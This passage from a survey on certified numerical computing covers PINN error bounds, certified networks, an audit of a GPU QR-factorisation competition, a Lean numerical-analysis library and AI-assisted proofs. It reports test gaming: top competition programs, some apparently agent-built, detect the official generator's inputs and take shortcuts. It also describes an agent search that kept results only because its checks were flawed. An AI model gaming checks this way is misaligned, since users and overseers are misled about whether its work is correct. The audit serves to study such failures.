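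Later in 2022 Hillebrecht and Unger extended their approach to partial differential equations and applied it to the transport, heat, Navier–Stokes and Klein–Gordon equations. The bounds replace L with constants that describe how the equation magnifies disturbances, and errors in the boundary values can add a significant term. Finding these constants is hard for realistic problems. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) develops ways to estimate them numerically and applies them to slow viscous flow. An estimate that is too low can make the bound false, so the result is a certificate only if the constants also have proven bounds. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) adds lower bounds on the error, which let users see how much an upper bound might overstate it.

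The residual also needs a bound between the sample points. ∂-CROWN obtains one by extending the verifier CROWN's bounds from a network's outputs to its derivatives. This limits how badly the network violates the equation anywhere in the domain, but bounding the error in the solution also requires a stability constant. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check CROWN-type bounds that outside programs supply, and its examples include physics-informed networks.

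A poor choice of certificate can make a bound useless even for an accurate solution. Dovelos tried an alternative to the Prager–Synge bound that allows currents that do not quite conserve charge and adds a penalty for the violation. He used the available current that took the least computation, an average of σ∇v over neighbouring cells. For his solver's solution, whose field has size 0.10, the penalty was about 3,100, and 99% of the squared violation came from two cells one nanometre wide. A better current would reduce the penalty, and one that conserves charge exactly would remove it.

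### Certified networks and language models

Some recent projects certify the network in advance, so users don't have to check each answer. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images and text, to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic. At each step, the model receives the current operation and three cells of a worksheet, and outputs the next digits and operation. Only 2,446 of these views can occur. If the model handles all of them correctly, and the ordinary program that moves the view along the sheet is also correct, every calculation of any length is exact. The model passed the check on all 2,446 views on a laptop, with enough margin to absorb the rounding differences Mohsenvand measured on that machine. It then solved 200 of 200 test problems, including 50 greatest common divisors at a median of 7 seconds each. This guarantee covers every input, whereas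 a self-proving model succeeds on average. However, users have to trust the surrounding program, which nobody has formally verified, and repeat the check on new hardware.

In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program that sets every weight of a small network from a plain-language description. Most of the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions, so single-precision sums can be exact in any order, as Jia and Rinard had suggested for networks with restricted numbers. Testing every input then proves the network correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 25 of the 30 networks Claude Opus 5.5 wrote as exact on the first submission. The other five computed taxes and were within 11 cents of the right amount for every whole-dollar input in one fixed run. The researchers designed the certificates themselves. The proofs do not hold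 on hardware that reduces the precision of numbers to save time.

None of these projects, from self-proving models to *Spec2Weights*, trained a general language model to attach certificates to real-valued answers. Models trained to write formal proofs come closest. Amit and colleagues count them as self-proving because a proof assistant serves as the verifier. In the work on Moser's problem, general models wrote the search programs that produced the numerical certificates.

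## Audits and records of AI-produced numerical work

AI coding agents can now write numerical programs faster than experts can review them. If a program supplies no certificate, its users have to rely on tests. In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of graphics-processor programmers, held a competition that shows that passing a fixed set of tests can mean little. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited the competition's five highest-ranked programs.

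### QR programs that passed every official test

The task was *QR factorisation*, which writes a matrix A as a product QR, where Q is orthogonal (QᵀQ = I) and R is upper triangular (all zeros below the diagonal). Competitors had to factorise batches of square matrices in single precision. The organisers ran each program on 22 test cases and then on 12 more, which they also timed. They ranked the programs that passed every case by speed. The winner was 107 times faster than the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's QR routine.

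The official checker required every returned number to be finite and two residuals to be small:

‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20nε‖A‖₁ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100nε.

Here n is the number of rows, ε is 2⁻²³, and ‖M‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in a column of M. The first residual measures how well the factors reproduce A, and the second measures how far Q is from orthogonal. Both are needed because the first is zero when Q = R = 0, and the second is zero when Q = I, whatever R is.

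Fountoulakis and colleagues used the organisers' generator to produce 1,050 test cases from ten families of matrices and ran the official checker on the results.

| Program | Failures in 1,050 cases | Families with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 155 | 9 of 10 |
| 2nd place | 46 | 2 of 10 |
| 3rd place | 327 | 9 of 10 |
| 4th place | 3 | 1 of 10 |
| 5th place | 357 | 10 of 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 of 10 |

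A matrix is rank-deficient if some of its columns are combinations of others. The winning program returned factors containing infinite or undefined values for every such matrix with 32, 176 or 352 rows. The baseline handled all of these matrices, so the requirements were achievable.

Bad luck in the choice of official tests does not explain the winner's result, because a program that fails 15% of the audit's cases would pass 34 cases drawn at random from them only about 0.4% of the time. But competitors could revise and resubmit their programs many times, which favours code that fits the official tests. For a program as reliable as the one in fourth place, 34 tests are too few to reliably reveal failures, since it would pass them all about 91% of the time. These percentages depend on the audit's mix of matrices and are not failure rates for any particular application.

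Four of the five programs check whether their input resembles the official generator's output at the scored sizes, and run special code if it does. One inspects four matrices from a batch of order-1024 matrices. If they match the generator's nearly rank-deficient construction, the program factorises only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

The audit also covered an earlier QR competition and two on related problems, Cholesky factorisation and symmetric eigenvalues. Across all four competitions, 18 of the 20 leading programs failed on some new input. Fountoulakis and colleagues reran failures from the Cholesky and eigenvalue competitions and reproduced them for seven of the eight programs that had failed. The eighth had failed 85 times but passed all 15 reruns, and they could not determine why. They did not rerun the QR failures in fresh installations, so a few of those might also be intermittent.

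It is less clear how much of the code AI wrote. The organisers invited entries from "you and your agents", and two participants, both new to QR, described building their entries with coding agents. One made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks and came twelfth out of 183. The other ran nearly 2,000 experiments in fifteen days and came fifth. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite an account of AI use for only one of the five audited QR programs. That program failed most often, but the audit had no comparison group of competition programs written without AI, so it does not show that AI made the code worse. The audit does show that fast code can pass a competition's tests and still be unreliable.

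### Checking every output

The official checker tests each output separately and doesn't need information about the program that produced it, so a user could run it on every factorisation and call NVIDIA's routine whenever an output fails. The fourth-ranked program already uses a standard routine for some inputs. All the outputs that the audit traced to this routine passed. The three failures came from the program's own faster methods, and checking every output would have caught them.

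The drawback is that computing QᵀA and QᵀQ takes more arithmetic than the factorisation itself, so much of the 107-fold speedup would probably disappear. A randomised check like Freivalds' would only multiply matrices by vectors, but it would need a new analysis because the two sides here agree only approximately.

The checker's tolerance matters too. Fountoulakis and colleagues rounded the input matrices to *bfloat16*, which keeps 8 of the 24 significant bits of single precision, and then ran the baseline. The checker rejected all 300 results for matrices with 32 or 176 rows, but only 49 of the 450 for matrices with 1,024 or more. The tolerance grows with the matrix size n, and at n = 4096 it allows a relative residual of almost 1%. The checker applied its rule correctly, but the rule was so loose that a program could discard two thirds of the significant bits in a large matrix and usually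 pass.

### Missing theorems about numerical methods

A proven error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, which no set of tests can do. Few such bounds exist in formal libraries. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched the about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, the main mathematics library for Lean, and found only 13 that concern finite precision, conditioning, stability or the convergence of numerical methods. All 13 are in two files, one about an experimental model of floating-point numbers and one about the error of the trapezoid rule.

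Other collections also contain little about numerical methods. Of the 7,091 problems in four widely used Lean problem sets, one concerns a numerical method (three steps of gradient descent in exact arithmetic). In the main archive of Isabelle proofs, 12 of 1,040 entries concern numerical methods, as do 19 of 593 released packages for Rocq. These counts come from keyword searches, which can miss relevant results. The Mathlib count also leaves out 104 results about matrix algorithms in exact arithmetic and separate libraries such as FloatLib.

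Fountoulakis and colleagues are building VSCL, a Lean library that had reached about 1.7 million lines in November 2026. It includes selected results from all 28 chapters of Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, along with material on differential equations, probability and optimisation. The results build on one another. For example, the error bound for multiplying two matrices uses the bound for multiplying a matrix by a vector, which uses the bound for a dot product.

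AI agents write the formal statements and the proofs. Before anyone attempts a proof, other agents compare the statement with the textbook. If a printed claim is false, the agents have to prove a counterexample and a corrected version. Lean then checks the proofs. Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that separate AI reviewers can make the same mistake when comparing statements, and suggest adding targeted checks by experts.

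They also tested whether the library helps with new results. GPT-6 Sol attempted to prove 60 statements from 54 research papers, three times with access to VSCL and three times without. All 360 attempts succeeded, so the library made no difference to what the model could prove. Access cut the average time by 57% when VSCL contained one substantial result relevant to the proof, and by 62% when it contained two or more. When it contained none, the proofs took slightly longer because the model spent time searching for useful results. A language model decided which results counted as relevant.

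VSCL's error bounds assume that no operation overflows or underflows. They therefore do not cover a program that returns infinite values, as the winning QR program did, or the kind of underflow that probably gave a neural network a Lipschitz constant of zero. Fountoulakis and colleagues plan a tool called VERNA that would test programs against the bounds in the library. If a program's error exceeds a proven bound for its algorithm, the program must either have a fault or violate the bound's assumptions. A program whose error stays within the bound could still be wrong, because worst-case bounds are often loose.

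### Better bounds for two constants

In research mathematics, AI agents have helped produce numerical certificates. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, used agents to improve the known bounds on two constants.

*Grothendieck's constant*, K_G, relates the maxima of two optimisation problems. Given a table of numbers aᵢⱼ, the first problem is to maximise the sum of all aᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ, where each xᵢ and yⱼ is 1 or −1. The second replaces these signs with vectors of length 1 and the product xᵢyⱼ with their inner product, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The second maximum is never more than K_G times the first, however large the table. For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the maxima are 2 and 2√2, so K_G is at least √2.

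In 1977 Jean-Louis Krivine proved that K_G is at most π/(2 ln(1 + √2)), or about 1.78221. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2011 that K_G is smaller than this bound, but they did not say by how much. Li and colleagues proved that the difference is at least 10⁻¹⁷.

*Korenblum's constant* concerns pairs of analytic functions f and g on the unit disc, where |f| is smaller than |g| everywhere in the ring between radius c and radius 1. If c is small enough, f must also have the smaller mean square over the whole disc. Korenblum's constant is the upper limit on such c. Li and colleagues raised its lower bound from 0.3554 to 0.356565. The best upper bound they cite is about 0.678.

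The agents improved estimates inside existing proofs instead of looking for new proofs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with polygons inscribed in a circle of radius 1. If sin x > x − x³/c for all positive x, then half the perimeter of a polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides differs from π by less than (4/c)/4ⁿ. The first version of the proof uses c = 4. Using c = 6, which is also valid, reduces the error bound by a third and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

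For each constant, Li and colleagues first wrote the existing proof in Lean as a network of lemmas, with some known facts as assumptions. One agent then chose an estimate to improve, a second edited the Lean code and a third decided whether to accept the result. Lean checked that the final bound followed from the estimates. Lean took the numerical estimates as axioms, and a separate program recomputed each one with Arb.

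The central lemma for K_G depends on 16 axioms. Three are Lean's standard ones, nine are facts about inverse functions from the 2011 paper, one concerns the region the computation covers, and three are numerical bounds. A reader has to trust Arb and the program that calls it, and also that each axiom matches the quantity the program computes. Keller's bounds for Moser's worm problem needed only Lean's three standard axioms.

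### A series without a tail bound

During the work on K_G, the agents were trying to reduce C_r, which bounds the error of an approximation in the central lemma. In a single day they reduced it from about 8 × 10¹⁴ to 1/268,000, and every numerical check passed. But the checks evaluated an infinite series by adding a fixed number of terms, without bounding the rest. Arb's enclosure of the truncated sum was correct, but it did not establish the axiom, which was about the full series.

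Li and colleagues credit their system with discovering the flaw, and directed the repair themselves. The new checks used an integral in place of the series, and the smallest value of C_r that the agents could certify with them was 2/7, about 77,000 times larger than before. The earlier value might still be true, but the computation had not proved it. Li and colleagues did not keep two data files that the final checks read, so anyone rerunning those checks has to regenerate the files first.

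The agents could benefit from the flaw without looking for it, since a search that keeps every change the checks accept will also keep changes that look better only because the checks are wrong. The formal part of the proof did not protect against this, because Lean accepts axioms without proof.

### Which parts of the system helped

Li and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which mattered. They restarted from a partly improved version of each proof and gave every setting at least the computing budget that the full system had used. Smaller values are better for C_r and larger ones for Korenblum's constant.

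| Setting | C_r, starting from 1 | Korenblum bound, starting from 0.35646 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0000025 | 0.35658 |
| One model with feedback but no tools | 0.004 | 0.35648 |
| Independent attempts without feedback | 0.071 | no improvement |
| Full set of agents without the Lean outline | no improvement | no improvement |

Without the outline, the agents wrote 5,646 lines of valid Lean for Korenblum's constant, rebuilding parts of the theory, but never improved the bound. This suggests that most of the benefit came from showing the agents which estimates they could improve. The evidence is thin because each setting had only one run. In a separate test, five runs of the full system from the same starting point improved C_r by factors ranging from about 10^4.7 to 10^10.5. The C_r values in the table also come from the flawed checks, so they compare search performance across settings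 but are not proven bounds.

Later work soon improved on both results. According to Li and colleagues, the best upper bound on K_G is now 1.7799, an improvement on Krivine's bound more than 10¹⁴ times as large as theirs. Frank Wikström used a different method to raise the lower bound on Korenblum's constant to 0.4263, a gain about 60 times as large as the earlier one. Refining the estimates in a proof can improve a bound only as far as the proof's overall strategy allows.

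### Candidates that exploited numerical error

In *NeuralCert*, Roeling (2026) found that a neural network can also exploit errors in its own scoring program. The network was used in a search related to prime numbers, which involves a constant M_k for each whole number k. If M_k is greater than 8, there are infinitely many groups of three primes within some fixed distance of each other, and a smaller k generally gives a smaller distance. Every suitable function gives a lower bound on M_k in the form of a ratio of two integrals, so a neural network can propose the function and only the value of the ratio needs a proof.

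Near k = 3600, the network found a function whose ratio appeared to be above 8. The function had a very sharp peak, and the program had inflated the ratio by using inconsistent scales when integrating the function. The value looked plausible because it was below the theoretical maximum of about 8.19 and remained stable on finer grids. Roeling discovered the error only when he reconstructed the function independently to certify it. Stability on finer grids had been equally misleading for the faulty solvers in Dovelos's ablation tests.

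Roeling's proven results for large k use the formula 1/(c + (k − 1)t), which the Polymath8b collaboration had already studied, rather than the network's function. His program encloses the integrals in ball arithmetic and adds separate bounds for the discretisation error and for the part of the range it leaves out. This proves that M₃₆₅₅ is at least 8.00006, which gives infinitely many groups of three primes within 33,118 of each other.

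For smaller k, Roeling converted the network's functions into polynomials with rational coefficients and computed the ratios exactly. At k = 25, this raised the Polymath8b bound from 3.3221426 to 3.3221511.

A second problem is to find how close to the origin a certain kind of function can have its last sign change. The search seemed to make progress, but its best candidates depended on linear systems with condition numbers of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸, too high for double precision, and they failed when recalculated with more digits. Roeling then rewrote the problem as a sequence of linear programs and, without the network, improved the known bound from 0.572990 to 0.572589. Exact integer arithmetic confirms that the resulting polynomial is never negative beyond the stated point.

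### An exact counterexample for AdaBoost

Language models contributed more directly to a result about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classification rules. In each round, AdaBoost picks the rule that does best on the weighted training examples, then gives more weight to the examples this rule gets wrong. In 2012, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether the weights always approach a repeating cycle. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gives a counterexample with 2,500 training examples and eight rules.

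The counterexample combines two small learning problems that both approach the same repeating pattern. They take turns of five rounds, and each turn goes to whichever problem is further from the pattern. A turn multiplies the distance by about 0.3074 in the first problem and 0.4515 in the second, so the distances stay in balance only if the first problem gets about 40% of the turns. In a repeating cycle this share would be a ratio of whole numbers, but Wang proves that it is irrational, so the weights never settle into a cycle.

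Ordinary simulation could not have established this, because after about 80 turns both distances would be below 10⁻¹⁶, and double-precision rounding errors would start to determine which problem goes next.

Wang worked with the models for about two weeks, using more than a hundred queries. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and criticised them in fresh conversations. After several failed attempts to prove that the weights always cycle, Claude suggested in one summary a counterexample built from two systems with incompatible rates. Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue this, and it produced the construction. Verification then took more than a month. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced the number of training examples from 10³⁰ to 2,500.

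None of the checking relies on the models. A program follows the first 140 rounds in exact fractions and verifies the other finite calculations in the proof with exact algebra and intervals. Wang also checked the main inequalities in a second algebra system. A written proof covers what happens after those 140 rounds, and readers have to assess it for themselves.

### A smaller certificate for Sendov's conjecture

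A proof that uses less computation is easier for others to check, whether a person or an AI found it. One example is Sendov's conjecture, which states that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie in the unit disc, each zero is within distance 1 of a zero of the derivative. Mazur gave a computer-assisted proof in 2026, and Tao simplified the argument and formalised it in Lean. *A Scalar Optimization Proof of Sendov's Conjecture with Reduced Computer Assistance* (An, 2026) then replaced most of the remaining computation with ordinary analysis.

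Mazur and Tao had shown that a counterexample of degree n would make a function F at least 1 for some value of a parameter α between 0 and 17. An divides this range into 34 intervals and, on each, bounds F by a fixed number plus nine terms that depend on n. The difficulty is that n can be arbitrarily large.

One of the nine terms decreases as the degree rises. For each of the others, An proves that the ratio of each value to the previous one falls as the degree rises. Once that ratio drops below 1, the term only decreases, so a checker can confirm a proposed maximum by comparing it with the values at the two neighboring degrees. In one case, the term is multiplied by at least 1.0009 from degree 25 to 26 and by at most 0.9962 from 26 to 27, so its maximum is at degree 26.

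The certificate lists the degree at which each term is largest, and a short program checks about 300 values using exact fractions. The total for every interval is below 0.96654, which contradicts the requirement that F be at least 1. The result still depends on Mazur and Tao's reduction, which An does not reprove.

### Selection and independent checks

Like the published proofs in analysis, the mathematical papers are selected successes, so they cannot show how often AI-assisted searches succeed. Wang describes failed attempts, including flawed solutions that Gemini Deep Think presented as correct, but all on one problem. The GPU audit gives a success rate, but for programs selected for their speed, and the fastest programs may take the most shortcuts.

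Independent checking is also limited. Roeling, Wang and An each worked alone and supplied their own checkers. Roeling's verifier shares no code with his search program, which protects against many programming errors, but a misunderstanding of the mathematics could affect both programs. All three provide their checking code, so others can repeat the calculations. The GPU audit is harder to repeat. Fountoulakis and colleagues provide a script for rerunning a QR test, but the organisers' public dataset does not include the programs from the first QR competition.
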